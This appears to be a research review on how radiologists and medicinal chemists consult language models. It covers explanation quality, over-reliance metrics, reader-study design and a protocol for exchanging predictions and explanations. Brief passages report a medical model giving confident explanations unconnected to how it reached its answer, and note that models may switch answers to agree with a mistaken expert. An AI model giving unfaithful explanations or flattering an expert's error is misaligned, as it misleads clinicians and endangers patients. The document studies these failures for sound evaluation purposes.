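# Large language models as collaborators with radiologists and medicinal chemists: what exchanging explanations can and cannot deliver

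## What radiologists and medicinal chemists ask of a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a computer system that learns from text and answers questions in ordinary language. Radiologists, the physicians who diagnose disease from X-rays, CT and MRI scans, consult these models about difficult images, often through the same consumer chatbots patients use, according to *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025). Medicinal chemists, who design molecules that may become drugs, consult them about which molecule to make next and how to make it. In both fields, the model gives an answer and an explanation, which here means the reasons it states for the answer, whether or not those reasons produced it. The expert can then question the reasons, add facts or object.

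### The radiologist's task

*Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) divides a radiologist's work into four steps: detecting something on the image that may matter, recognising it as abnormal, characterising it as a particular type of lesion, and settling on a diagnosis. For example, a radiologist might notice a hazy white patch low in one lung on a chest X-ray. They then describe where it is, how large it is and how sharp its edges are, and make a ranked list of possible causes, called a differential diagnosis. The list might include pneumonia, fluid from a failing heart, inhaled stomach contents and bleeding into the air sacs. The patient's history helps them choose from it, since a fever makes pneumonia more likely and known heart disease makes fluid more likely.

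Most mistakes happen when the radiologist fails to notice an abnormality. Waite and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which missed findings made up 60–80% of interpretive errors. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* attributes the other 20–40% to cognitive errors, where the radiologist sees the abnormality but misjudges what it means. A text-only model has no access to the image, so the radiologist must find the abnormality and describe it before they can discuss it with the model. The model can therefore help only with cognitive errors, apart from suggesting where else to look.

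*Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis* (Kim, Wihl and colleagues, 2025) illustrates such a consultation well. Between November 2023 and July 2024, six radiology residents in Munich worked through brain scans, using GPT-4, a text model that OpenAI has since superseded, for half of them. The sample prompts gave the patient's age range, sex and symptoms, described what the scan showed, and asked for the most likely diagnoses. Residents could write their own prompts and ask follow-up questions, and for each scan they submitted up to three diagnoses in order of likelihood. A radiologist had marked the abnormality on every scan with an arrow, so the residents had little need to search for it.

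*AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much*, an AuntMinnieEurope article on a study of GPT-4.1, reports that the researchers expect radiologists to consult a model on hard cases and to gain little from it when they can reach a confident diagnosis quickly. Residents have a further reason to use one, because heavy workloads leave them less time with a supervisor. *Supporting Radiology Resident Education and Clinical Decision-Making With Large Language Models* suggests that a model that answers follow-up questions can partly fill a mentor's role.

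### The chemist's two tasks

Early in a drug project, chemists usually have a "lead", a molecule that acts on the intended target in the body but would not yet make a usable medicine. In lead optimisation, they repeatedly modify this molecule to improve several properties at once. (Some papers call this ligand optimisation, a ligand being a small molecule that binds to a target protein.) *HALO* (Jeon, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which chemists keep the scaffold, the central structure that gives the molecule its activity, and vary the R-groups, the fragments attached to the scaffold.

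Improving one property of a compound can worsen another. Suppose a compound blocks its target well but barely dissolves in water. The chemist swaps one R-group for a more polar fragment and the solubility improves, but the change may also make the compound more toxic to the liver or heart. Another fragment might reduce the toxicity but weaken the binding. Jeon and colleagues put the number of possible variants around a single scaffold at roughly ten thousand to a million, far more than anyone could make. *Lead Optimization in Discovery Drug Metabolism and Pharmacokinetics* presents a case study of a hepatitis C programme at Schering-Plough, where chemists, biologists and specialists in drug metabolism had to find one molecule that was active, behaved acceptably in the body and was safe enough for its intended use.

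The chemist's other task is to plan how to make the molecule. In retrosynthesis, the chemist works backwards from the target molecule to available chemicals, replacing a molecule with simpler precursors at each step. The number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of steps. A step that looks sensible by itself may also leave precursors that the planner cannot easily trace back to suitable starting materials (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Rachel*).

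Chemists have preferences about synthesis routes, such as running the riskiest reactions early, and a language model lets them state these in words. Nguyen, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Synthelite* with a target molecule that contains a pyrazole, a ring of three carbon and two nitrogen atoms. Given no preference, their system (running on Claude 4.5 Sonnet) planned a route that avoided building the ring. When the prompt asked it to form the pyrazole late, it planned a route that built the ring in the final reaction. When asked to form the pyrazole early, it planned a third route that built the ring near the start.

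Real projects combine both tasks. *Open Science Discovery of Potent Non-Covalent SARS-CoV-2 Main Protease Inhibitors* describes a crowdsourced search for a COVID-19 drug in which non-conversational software estimated the potency of proposed molecules and planned how to synthesize them. Experienced chemists weighed these predictions and decided which molecules to make.

### From a score to a conversation

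Earlier software for medical images typically returned a score, such as a probability of pneumonia, or a heatmap colouring the regions that most influenced the prediction. Radiologists could not ask the software questions about either.

Vision-language models take images as well as text, so they can comment on a patch that the radiologist never mentioned and, in principle, help with detection too. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) describes the design as a language model paired with an image encoder, which turns the picture into numbers the language model can process. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, June 2026) reports that the US drug and device regulator granted breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but is not an approval, to two devices that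 draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to check.

Some models also write a chain-of-thought explanation, which gives step-by-step reasoning along with the answer. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this for chest X-rays. They argue that clinicians rely on stepwise reasoning, while most vision-language models offer only predictions.

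A language model lets the expert respond to its answers. A radiologist can mention an old operation that wasn't in the prompt, ask why the model ranked one diagnosis above another, object that the location is wrong for that disease, and get a revised list. The Munich residents sent about two queries per case on average, and some valued being able to build on earlier questions.

*Synthelite* gives an example of why reasons can be more useful to a chemist than a number. In one planning run, the model generated a warning that an unprotected amine group in its first route might poison the palladium catalyst, and its second route added a protecting group. Nguyen and colleagues used a separate model to score the routes, and the score rose from 5 to 10 out of 10. A chemist can check the warning about the catalyst against experience but can do little with a score of 5. Nguyen and colleagues suggest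 that in practice chemists could supply such criticism themselves. A revised answer is not necessarily better, though, since a model can also change its answer to agree with an expert who is wrong.

### Correct, faithful and plausible explanations

The value of such an exchange depends on how good the explanations are, and "good" can mean several things. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) distinguish three meanings in *Fool Me Once?*, a study of explanations for chest X-rays. An explanation is correct if its statements about the case are true, faithful if it reflects what determined the model's answer, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing.

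Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, gave four openly available models the same chest X-ray from a public collection. The collection lists it as showing a pneumothorax, a lung that has collapsed because air has got between it and the chest wall. Each model had to answer yes or no to whether a pneumothorax was present and briefly explain. Two of them, MedGemma and Lingshu, answered yes and described the line that marks the edge of the collapsed lung. HuatuoGPT-Vision answered no, explaining that the lungs were well expanded, that no air was visible outside them, and that the structures in the middle of the chest had not shifted.

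That explanation is plausible, since it names the signs a radiologist would look for and expresses no doubt. It is also incorrect, because the film does show a pneumothorax. There is strong evidence that it is unfaithful too. HuatuoGPT-Vision answered no to all 864 pneumothorax questions in the test, half of them about films with a collapsed lung and half about films without one, so the state of the lung did not decide the answer. Kale and Bajwa could recover the pneumothorax from the model's internal activity with a simple classifier, so the information was present in the model but did not change its answer.

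If HuatuoGPT-Vision gives the same explanation for one of the 432 films without a pneumothorax, the statement that the lungs are well expanded may well be true, in which case a radiologist who checks it against the film will find nothing wrong. The explanation is then plausible and correct but still unfaithful, and the radiologist has learned nothing about whether the model can detect a collapsed lung.

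The collection's labels come from written reports, and some of its pneumothorax films were taken after treatment and show a chest drain. Kale and Bajwa therefore repeated the test on a second collection, in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax by hand. HuatuoGPT-Vision missed all 432 of those as well. The model is small, so its failure rate is weak evidence about larger models, but the distinction does not depend on that rate.

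A model can also answer correctly without using the image. Lotfinia and colleagues gave a language model the questions about a set of chest X-rays without the X-rays, and it got 91.8% right on a block of questions where the finding was always present, so answering yes every time would have scored 100%. Longer reasoning doesn't reliably show how the model reached its answer either. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) cites earlier work on text-only models in which the written chain of thought did not necessarily represent the process behind the answer.

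An expert can judge an explanation's plausibility by reading it, and its correctness by comparing it with the film or the molecule. Faithfulness is harder to judge because testing it takes an experiment, such as swapping in another patient's X-ray to see whether the answer changes.

### Trust and over-reliance

Trust is the degree to which an expert believes that a model's advice is sound. Over-reliance is the behaviour of following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. An experimenter who knows the right answers can count both errors, ideally by recording the expert's answer before and after the advice, but usually has to measure trust with a questionnaire. Kim and colleagues use the older term "automation bias" for people's inclination to go along with incorrect recommendations from automated systems, and cite a mammography study in which experienced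 readers were also susceptible to it.

How people feel about a tool is a poor guide to how they use it. AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* reports a 2026 survey of American physicians of all kinds, in which more than 81% used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023, and 88% worried about losing skills. Unless the two figures describe very different groups, most of the users must share the worry. This suggests that asking experts whether they are wary will not reveal whether they act warily, though it is not evidence of over-reliance, since a physician who follows good advice is relying on it appropriately. Kayser and colleagues recorded how far participants agreed with the model's advice on every X-ray, separately from how useful they found the explanation, because people may prefer a kind of explanation that leads them to misjudge the model.

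### How each field learns whether the advice was right

Researchers can count over-reliance only if they know the right answer, and the two fields differ a great deal in this respect. A tissue sample or the patient's later course may confirm a radiologist's diagnosis. Of the forty Munich brain scans, seventeen had a diagnosis from tissue. For the other twenty-three, two neuroradiologists had independently reached the same diagnosis after looking at the follow-up information. More than half of the reference answers therefore rest partly on expert judgement, which is normal in a field where, as Waite and colleagues note, expert opinion establishes what counts as an error. Still, archived scans already have a reference answer, so a researcher can score a reader's diagnosis the same day.

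There are no archived results for a newly designed molecule, so somebody must make and test it, then use the result to design the next one. Chemists call this loop the design–make–test–analyse cycle. Williams, Pickett and colleagues (2026) write in *Query Matters* that a new compound typically takes about six reaction steps, each lasting at least a day and often much longer, followed by around a week of testing in a large company's own laboratories. That comes to roughly two weeks per compound at best. *Digital Alchemy*, a review of machine learning in drug discovery, estimates that traditional lead optimisation can take dozens of cycles.

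*Insights into early stage of antibiotic development in small- and medium-sized enterprises* surveyed small firms, four of which had completed lead optimisation. One took less than a year, one took between one and two years, and two took between two and four years. Three disclosed their costs, and two of those had spent between €1 million and €5 million. Jeon and colleagues put a drug's whole path to market at about 14 years and nearly $2 billion.

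Researchers who study language models in chemistry tend to use measures that are easier to obtain than laboratory results. Williams and colleagues replaced laboratory tests with docking scores, which are computed estimates of how well a molecule fits its target. Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.5, working inside their planning system, mapped out complete synthesis routes for 111 of 120 target molecules, with a source for every starting chemical. That is a strong result for planning, but they state that it does not amount to laboratory synthesis. A chemist who accepts a bad suggestion because the reasons sounded right may not discover the mistake for weeks, and researchers who stop at predicted properties may never discover it.

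### Better judgement or better persuasion

Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate the factual correctness of each explanation separately from whether the model's advice was right, and the two did not always match. The radiologists gave poor ratings to the model's explanations for one film even though it had correctly identified aspiration (inhaled material in the lungs). They gave good ratings to its explanations for another film, where it had wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs.

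A model's explanations can help an expert only to the extent that they differ noticeably between good and bad advice. If they get visibly worse when the model is wrong, reading and questioning them should help a radiologist or chemist reject wrong answers and keep right ones. If they are equally fluent either way, they will push the expert towards agreement, and the expert's accuracy will rise or fall depending on how good the model is. Raising an objection might reveal a weakness that wasn't apparent in the first explanation, or it might just produce another convincing reply.

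## How to measure a model's effect on expert decisions

To find out whether an explanation improved a radiologist's judgement or merely swayed it, a researcher needs to know what the radiologist would have decided without the explanation. A radiologist can't read the same scan for the first time both with and without the explanation, so the researcher has to estimate that decision from the same radiologist's reading on another day, a different radiologist's reading, or an answer the radiologist gave before seeing the model's advice.

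### Study designs

A reader study is an experiment in which clinicians interpret the same cases under different conditions. In a crossover reader study, each clinician reads every case both with and without the model, with a gap between the two readings so that they can forget the first. *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports a large crossover study, run between March and July 2024, in which 61 readers from 17 countries looked for clinically significant prostate cancer. The study used a non-conversational system that marked suspicious areas and scored each patient from 1 to 10. Each reader read 60 scans, half with the system and half without. Four weeks later, they read all 60 again in a new order, with the conditions swapped.

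Since every reader works under both conditions, differences in readers' skill and in the difficulty of scans cancel out. The design is less informative about individual decisions. Twilt and colleagues' readers gave the same patient different scores in the two sessions in 33% of 3,660 comparisons, but some of those scores would have changed without any advice, because people are not perfectly consistent over four weeks.

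A randomised comparison between groups avoids second readings. The researcher randomly assigns some people to use the model and others to work without it, or gives each group a different kind of explanation. The groups may still differ in skill by chance. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) randomly divided 200 people recruited online into two groups and asked them to spot fake hotel reviews with a text classifier's help. One group saw only the classifier's verdict, and the other also saw which words had influenced it. Before any advice, the verdict-only group got 55.5% of reviews right and the explanation group 53.9%. After the advice, the verdict-only group got 53.9% right and the explanation group 56.3%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

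Schemmer and colleagues could say more than that because they also used a third design, answer-then-revise. Each participant answered alone, saw the advice, and then kept or changed the answer. The verdict-only group lost 1.6 percentage points and the explanation group gained 2.5, and the difference between these changes was significant (p = 0.02). Answer-then-revise is the most informative design for studying persuasion because it records which way the advice moved each person on each case.

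*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) points out two drawbacks of the answer-then-revise design, in which experts answer before seeing the model's output and can then change their answer. People may cling to their first answer, and in many workplaces they see the software's output before they have formed a view. *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues) tested both orders with eight radiologists reading prostate MRI. The radiologists first diagnosed 75 cases using answer-then-revise. At least 30 days later, they read 100 cases with an image classifier's prediction on screen from the start. They followed the classifier more often the second time, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Chen and colleagues had also told each radiologist how accurate the radiologist and the classifier had been in the first round,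 so it is unclear whether the feedback or the new order caused the change.

Satisfaction ratings are the easiest measure to collect. A hospital can use them to judge whether its radiologists are likely to use a tool, but they are a weak measure of reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust questionnaire correlated only moderately with how often they followed the advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, clinicians rated written explanations the most useful but did worse with them when the advice was wrong.

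### What to compare the model with

Internet search is a fairer comparison than no help for deciding whether to adopt a model, because a resident without a model would normally look up an unfamiliar pattern online. If the comparison group isn't allowed to search, the model's measured effect includes the benefit of information that any reference site would have supplied.

In a study of explanations, every participant needs to get the model's answer, but only some should get the reasons for it. Otherwise the researcher can't tell whether the reasons helped or the answer alone would have done as much.

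The model's own score is the comparison that researchers leave out most easily, and it can change the conclusion. Twilt and colleagues measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen patient with cancer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect reader scores 1 and a guesser 0.5. Their readers scored 0.882 unaided and 0.916 with the system, a clear gain, but the system alone scored 0.947. The readers had improved by following a system that would have done better without them, at least on this one question. (A radiologist looking at a prostate scan is responsible for everything else on it as well.)

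### Repeated decisions by the same reader

If eight radiologists each read 75 scans, they make 600 decisions, but those decisions are not independent. A cautious radiologist tends to be cautious on every scan, and several radiologists may misread the same misleading scan. An analysis that ignores these correlations will overstate the certainty of its results.

A standard correction for correlation between a reader's decisions divides the total number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of decisions per reader and r is the correlation between any two decisions by the same reader. The result is the effective number of decisions. If r is only 0.05 and each reader makes 75 decisions, the divisor is 4.7, so the 600 decisions carry about as much information as 128 independent ones. The correction does not account for all eight radiologists having read the same scans.

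Kayser and colleagues dealt with the problem by fitting a statistical model with a separate term for each participant's skill and each image's difficulty. Twilt and colleagues used an analysis of variance designed for studies in which many readers interpret many cases. Both approaches let researchers generalise their results to other readers and scans, which is usually what a hospital wants.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

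Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for the answer-then-revise design. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the expert switched to the right answer, counting only cases where the expert was first wrong and the model was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the expert kept the right answer, counting only cases where the expert was first right and the model was wrong. Both range from 0 to 1, and an expert who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on each.

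The researchers left out every case where the person's first answer matched the model's. If a radiologist's first answer, the model's answer and the radiologist's final answer are all pneumonia, nobody can tell whether the radiologist relied on the model or on their own judgment.

In the hotel experiment, people who saw no explanation had a RAIR of 0.30 and an RSR of 0.72, so they were much better at resisting bad advice than at accepting good advice. With explanations, RAIR rose to 0.39 (p = 0.05) and RSR fell to 0.69, a drop that could be due to chance. This is the desired pattern, but the evidence for the rise is borderline and the participants had no relevant expertise.

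The two measures are enough to calculate how advice changes accuracy, provided we also know how often the expert and the model are right on the same cases:

**assisted accuracy = unaided accuracy + (share where only the model is right × RAIR) − (share where only the expert is right × (1 − RSR))**

The first bracket is the share of all cases in which the expert corrects a mistake. The second is the share in which the expert abandons a right answer, here called a harmful reversal.

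The formula assumes that experts change their answer only when they disagree with the model, and then only to the model's answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides data to check this assumption in dermatology. Physicians answered 736 questions before and after seeing a language model's advice. All 110 changes from a wrong answer to a right one followed right advice, as the formula requires. Of the 23 changes from right to wrong, 17 followed wrong advice, but in the other six, physicians abandoned a right answer that the model had also given. The formula predicts an accuracy of 83.4%, and the actual figure was 82.6%, so the assumption caused little error in this study.

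In a real conversation, it is less safe to assume that the final answer will be one of the two first proposed. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a person and a model who exchange information may settle on a third. A radiologist who suspects a tumour might dispute the model's suggestion of an abscess and, while arguing, realise that the scan shows a stroke. Schemmer and colleagues set such cases aside as collaboration rather than reliance. A study of interactive explanation should count them separately, because they are among the best reasons to have the conversation. Some protocols also have both parties tag each message to show whether they accept the other's position, which helps show when someone changed their mind.

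### An invented example

Suppose a radiologist and a model each diagnose 100 cases. Both are right in 60, only the model is right in 20, only the radiologist in 10, and neither in 10. Alone, the radiologist gets 70 right and the model gets 80.

The radiologist now sees the model's answers with an explanation. Of the 20 cases where only the model was right, the radiologist corrects 12, a RAIR of 0.6. Of the 10 where only the radiologist was right, the radiologist keeps the right answer in 5, an RSR of 0.5. Accuracy rises from 70 to 77, still below the model's 80.

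Then the developer makes the explanations more persuasive. RAIR rises to 0.8 and RSR falls to 0.2.

| | No advice | Original explanation | More persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes corrected | – | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Right answers abandoned | – | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Final accuracy | 70 | 77 | 78 |

With the new explanation, harmful reversals rose from 5 to 8, and the radiologist became worse at noticing when the model was wrong. Average accuracy still rose by one point, but only because the model happened to be right more often than the radiologist in the cases where they disagreed. A study that reported only accuracy would therefore favour the new explanation.

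Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner that the model handles badly, so that only the model is right in 10 cases and only the radiologist is right in 20. The radiologist now gets 80 cases right unaided. If RAIR and RSR stay the same, they would get 76 right with the original explanation and 72 with the more persuasive one.

For a fixed model whose accuracy is known, it is reasonable to argue that a missed correction harms a patient as much as a harmful reversal does, so the explanation with the higher total is better. This argument is much weaker when the hospital keeps the radiologist to catch the model's mistakes, because the persuasive explanation has removed most of that protection.

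Real explanations can have this effect. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than those who saw explanations based on features of the case, and a lower RSR than those who saw no explanation. The intervals were wide, about 0 to 33 percentage points for the difference in RAIR and 1 to 25 for the difference in RSR, so the direction of the differences is better established than their size.

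### What the usual measures miss

Accuracy can rise just because people follow more advice. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model that is right in 70% of yes-or-no decisions. People who follow half of its advice at random are right 50% of the time. If they follow 90% of it, still at random, they are right 66% of the time, even though they are no better at judging when to trust it.

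They also describe two hypothetical explanations that both raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. In both cases, 70 of every 100 pieces of advice are right and 30 are wrong. People who see the first explanation reject all the wrong advice, but they are too suspicious and also reject 40 pieces of right advice. People who see the second reject only 10 pieces of right advice, but they accept all the wrong advice.

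*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding explanations raised the share of decisions where participants followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the experiment gives no good evidence that explanations helped participants tell right advice from wrong. Explanations made them follow advice more, and the size of this effect did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. In one of the comparisons, participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

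Confidence has a similar weakness. In the invented example, the more persuasive explanation would probably make the radiologist more confident both when correcting the 16 mistakes and when abandoning the 8 right answers. Usefulness ratings collected before the radiologist learns the diagnosis have the same problem, because an explanation that leads someone to abandon a right answer can feel as helpful as one that leads them to correct a mistake.

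A model's solo benchmark score is measured without the expert, so it does not show how their mistakes overlap. The invented model scores 80 and the radiologist 70. With the original overlap, perfect judgement about when to follow the model would get the radiologist to 90. Suppose instead that both were right in 70 cases, only the model in 10, and neither in 20. Their solo scores would be the same, but the model would be right whenever the radiologist was, so even perfect judgement could not get the radiologist past 80.

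### Complementary performance among radiologists

Complementary performance means that the expert and the model together do better than either alone. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only when it achieves this. When the model is more accurate than the expert, the expert must defend more of their own right answers against the model than they reject of the model's right answers. In the example with a RAIR of 0.6, the radiologist rejects 8 right answers from the model, so they would have to defend more than 8 of their own 10, but they defend only 5.

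*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (by 0.23 standard deviations). The combination beat both when the person was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Recent radiology studies mostly fit this pattern, though they tested image classifiers rather than language models that give explanations. Chen and colleagues' radiologists were right in 63.2% of cases alone and 66.2% after seeing the classifier's prediction, while the classifier was right in 69.3%. The assisted radiologists did not differ significantly from the classifier in that round, but they did significantly worse in the later one (69.6% against 76.0%). They rejected too many correct predictions. *Concurrent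 AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, with six readers and 100 patients, found no significant benefit from a commercial system (an AUROC of 0.87 with it and 0.86 without). Twilt and colleagues' larger study found a significant benefit, mainly among less experienced readers, whose AUROC rose by 0.053, compared with 0.018 for experts.

*Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) reports an exception. Eleven radiologists had a balanced accuracy of 0.698 alone and 0.743 with the model's support. Balanced accuracy gives each type of case equal weight. The model scored 0.824 alone and 0.841 with the radiologists' support. This last combination was more accurate than either the radiologists or the model alone, but it beat the model by only 0.017.

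Whether complementary performance is possible depends on how much the team members' mistakes overlap. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives a limit on this overlap for teams that choose between two answers according to each member's confidence. Its worked example has two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time. If they trained at the same institution and their errors have a correlation of 0.80, the pair probably can't outperform either radiologist alone, but with a correlation of 0.40 it can. The limit is an approximation for people who perform only slightly better than chance, so the exact cut-off should not be taken literally for skilled readers. The general point also applies to language models, which may have learned from the same textbooks as the radiologists they advise.

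*Human-AI Decision Making with Case Studies in Radiology* (Chen, 2025) compared the radiologists' decisions in the prostate study with the best possible decisions from the same information, and found room to improve on both the radiologists and the classifier. Diagnosing cancer only when the radiologist and the classifier both detected it would have outperformed either alone. This rule reduces false alarms but misses at least as many cancers as either alone, and someone would need to test it on new patients. Chen and colleagues also found that a majority vote among several assisted radiologists beat the classifier, although few hospitals could afford several readers for each scan.

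In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, the researcher Pranav Rajpurkar says radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves". Explanations are supposed to provide that knowledge, so relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) are a better test of them than accuracy.

### Threats to validity

The test cases may have been in the model's training data. The classifier in Chen and colleagues' study had an AUROC of 0.910 on its training cases and 0.730 on the new cases in the first round, so a reader study that used the training cases would have given radiologists far more accurate advice than they would get in practice. Developers of large language models rarely publish a full list of their training data, so the problem is harder to rule out for these models. The surest remedy is to use cases that were published after the model's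 training ended or never published. Chanda and colleagues tested their models on such cases but gave physicians questions from older public benchmarks.

This problem is worse in chemistry. To avoid weeks of laboratory work, researchers must use molecules with known results, and if those results are in a journal, the model may reproduce them from its training data. Unpublished results from a company's archive would make a much better test.

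Researchers also tend to show participants far more wrong advice than they would see at work. Schemmer and colleagues' classifier was right 86% of the time, but they chose reviews so that it was right on only half of them, and Kayser and colleagues fixed their model's accuracy at 70%. This makes over-reliance easier to measure, because an accurate model gives few chances to observe it. Chanda and colleagues could base their RSR on only 48 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 51% to 78%.

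Researchers can easily remove part of the distortion by putting the measured RAIR and RSR into the formula with realistic shares of right and wrong advice. But people also adjust their reliance to the adviser's skill. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work in which people relied too much on highly skilled systems and too little on weaker ones. A radiologist who has just watched a model fail half the time may well be more alert than one who has seen it succeed for a month, so an RSR measured with a model that fails that often is probably too high.

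Many tests replace the full case with a vignette, a short written summary. Rajpurkar's slides for the US Food and Drug Administration, *Measuring Performance of Generative AI*, list the steps an exam-style vignette leaves out. Someone has already gathered the patient's history, put it into medical terms and supplied a list of possible answers. Language models diagnosed less accurately when Rajpurkar and his colleagues made them obtain the same information by talking to a simulated patient. A radiology study makes the task easier in the same way if it shows one selected image or, like the Munich study of brain scans, marks the abnormality with an arrow.

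Most experiments last a single session, but reliance changes with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some rejected half of the flags and others almost none, so the result of a study with six or eight readers could depend heavily on who volunteers. The records do not show whether the radiologists had learned when the software was reliable or had stopped checking. To find out, researchers would have to measure RAIR and RSR in the same people at the start and again a year or two later.

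### Reporting the results

The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) notes that most radiology studies still test algorithms in isolation from the radiologists who would use them. Studies that do involve readers have adopted good practices from clinical research. Twilt et al. followed STARD, a reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy, and fixed their statistical analysis in advance. Chen et al. and Kayser et al. preregistered their experiments, which makes it harder to choose a favourable outcome later.

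Schoeffer and colleagues argue that researchers should always report accuracy and reliance together. For yes-or-no decisions, the model's accuracy, the share of its advice that people followed, and their final accuracy are enough to calculate how often people followed or overrode right and wrong advice. Adding the three percentages, subtracting 100 and halving the result gives the share of all decisions in which people followed right advice, and the other shares follow by subtraction. This works even if participants gave no answer before seeing the advice, but it doesn't distinguish people whom the model persuaded from people who already agreed with it. To make that distinction, researchers need to record participants' initial answers and count the cases in which both the model and the expert, only the model, only the expert, or neither was right.

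## A formal protocol for exchanging predictions and explanations

An expert's first and final answers show whether a conversation with a model changed their mind, but not what happened in the conversation. PXP, short for "predict and explain", is a set of rules for recording it. Two parties take turns sending a prediction and an explanation, and each labels its message to show how it responds to the other's last one. Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, designed the protocol so that a reader could tell from the labels alone whether each party had understood the other.

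### Michie's classes and the six axioms

The idea starts with Donald Michie, an early AI researcher who in 1988 classified learning programs by what they offer their users. A weak learner improves its own performance as it sees more data but need not explain what it has learned. Even a highly accurate image classifier can be weak in this sense. A strong learner must also express what it has learned in a form people can follow. An ultra-strong learner teaches its users, so that they perform better themselves. Michie had argued a few years earlier that people can follow only explanations that fit within the brain's limits on memory and computation, which he called the human window.

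Ultra-strong learning is a claim about human performance, so researchers can test it on people. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, did this for fault-finding in electrical circuits, a task outside medicine. Their measure is a simple difference:

**benefit of explanations = average score of people who studied the machine's explanations − average score of people who studied examples alone**

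Both groups take the test on new problems, and the learner can count as ultra-strong only if the difference is reliably above zero. Participants learned to pick the most informative test for locating a faulty component, then answered 15 questions about circuits, blocked water pipes and searches through ordered lists. Short explanations by human experts helped participants who started with higher scores. Explanations written by a chain of language models gave no advantage over studying the examples alone, although a panel of three language models, two of which had also written explanations for the study, had rated them more highly. The results are exploratory, but they are a reason not to use a model's rating of an explanation to predict how much it will help people.

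Michie's classes cover communication only from machine to human. But a radiologist or chemist also corrects the machine, which may or may not be able to use the correction. Baskar and colleagues noticed this gap and wrote six axioms, three for each direction. An explanation from either the human or the machine is intelligible to the other if the recipient ratifies it, refutes it, or performs better because of it.

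The list includes refutation because a person normally has to understand an argument to refute it. An explanation can therefore be intelligible in this sense without being correct, faithful or plausible. For example, a chemist who shows exactly why a proposed reaction would fail has found the model's explanation intelligible but incorrect and unconvincing. The axioms are incomplete by design, since an expert might understand an explanation and give no sign of it.

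### How a party chooses its tag

PXP assumes that each party has five functions. PREDICT gives an answer for the case, and EXPLAIN gives a reason for it. LEARN updates the party's view using what the other party has sent. MATCH checks whether two predictions are the same, and AGREE checks whether two explanations are. A party that receives a message compares it with its own current view, and the result determines the tag on its reply.

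| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictions match** | RATIFY | REVISE or REFUTE |
| **Predictions differ** | REVISE or REFUTE | REJECT |

Two readers of a chest X-ray would be in the bottom-left cell if they pointed to the same white patch low in the right lung, but one called it pneumonia and the other a partly collapsed lung. They would be in the top-right cell if both said pneumonia but pointed to different patches.

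In either of those cells, the receiver runs LEARN and then compares again. If its updated prediction and explanation both match the sender's, it replies with REVISE. Otherwise it replies with REFUTE and sends its own version, even if LEARN changed its prediction or explanation.

When neither the prediction nor the explanation matches, the receiver sends REJECT and does not run LEARN. This is a strange rule for a diagnostic conversation, because experts often have the most to gain from talking when they disagree about everything. The radiologist and model in the previous section disagreed over a tumour and an abscess before arriving at a diagnosis of stroke. Under PXP, their exchange would probably have ended after the first reply, with a REJECT.

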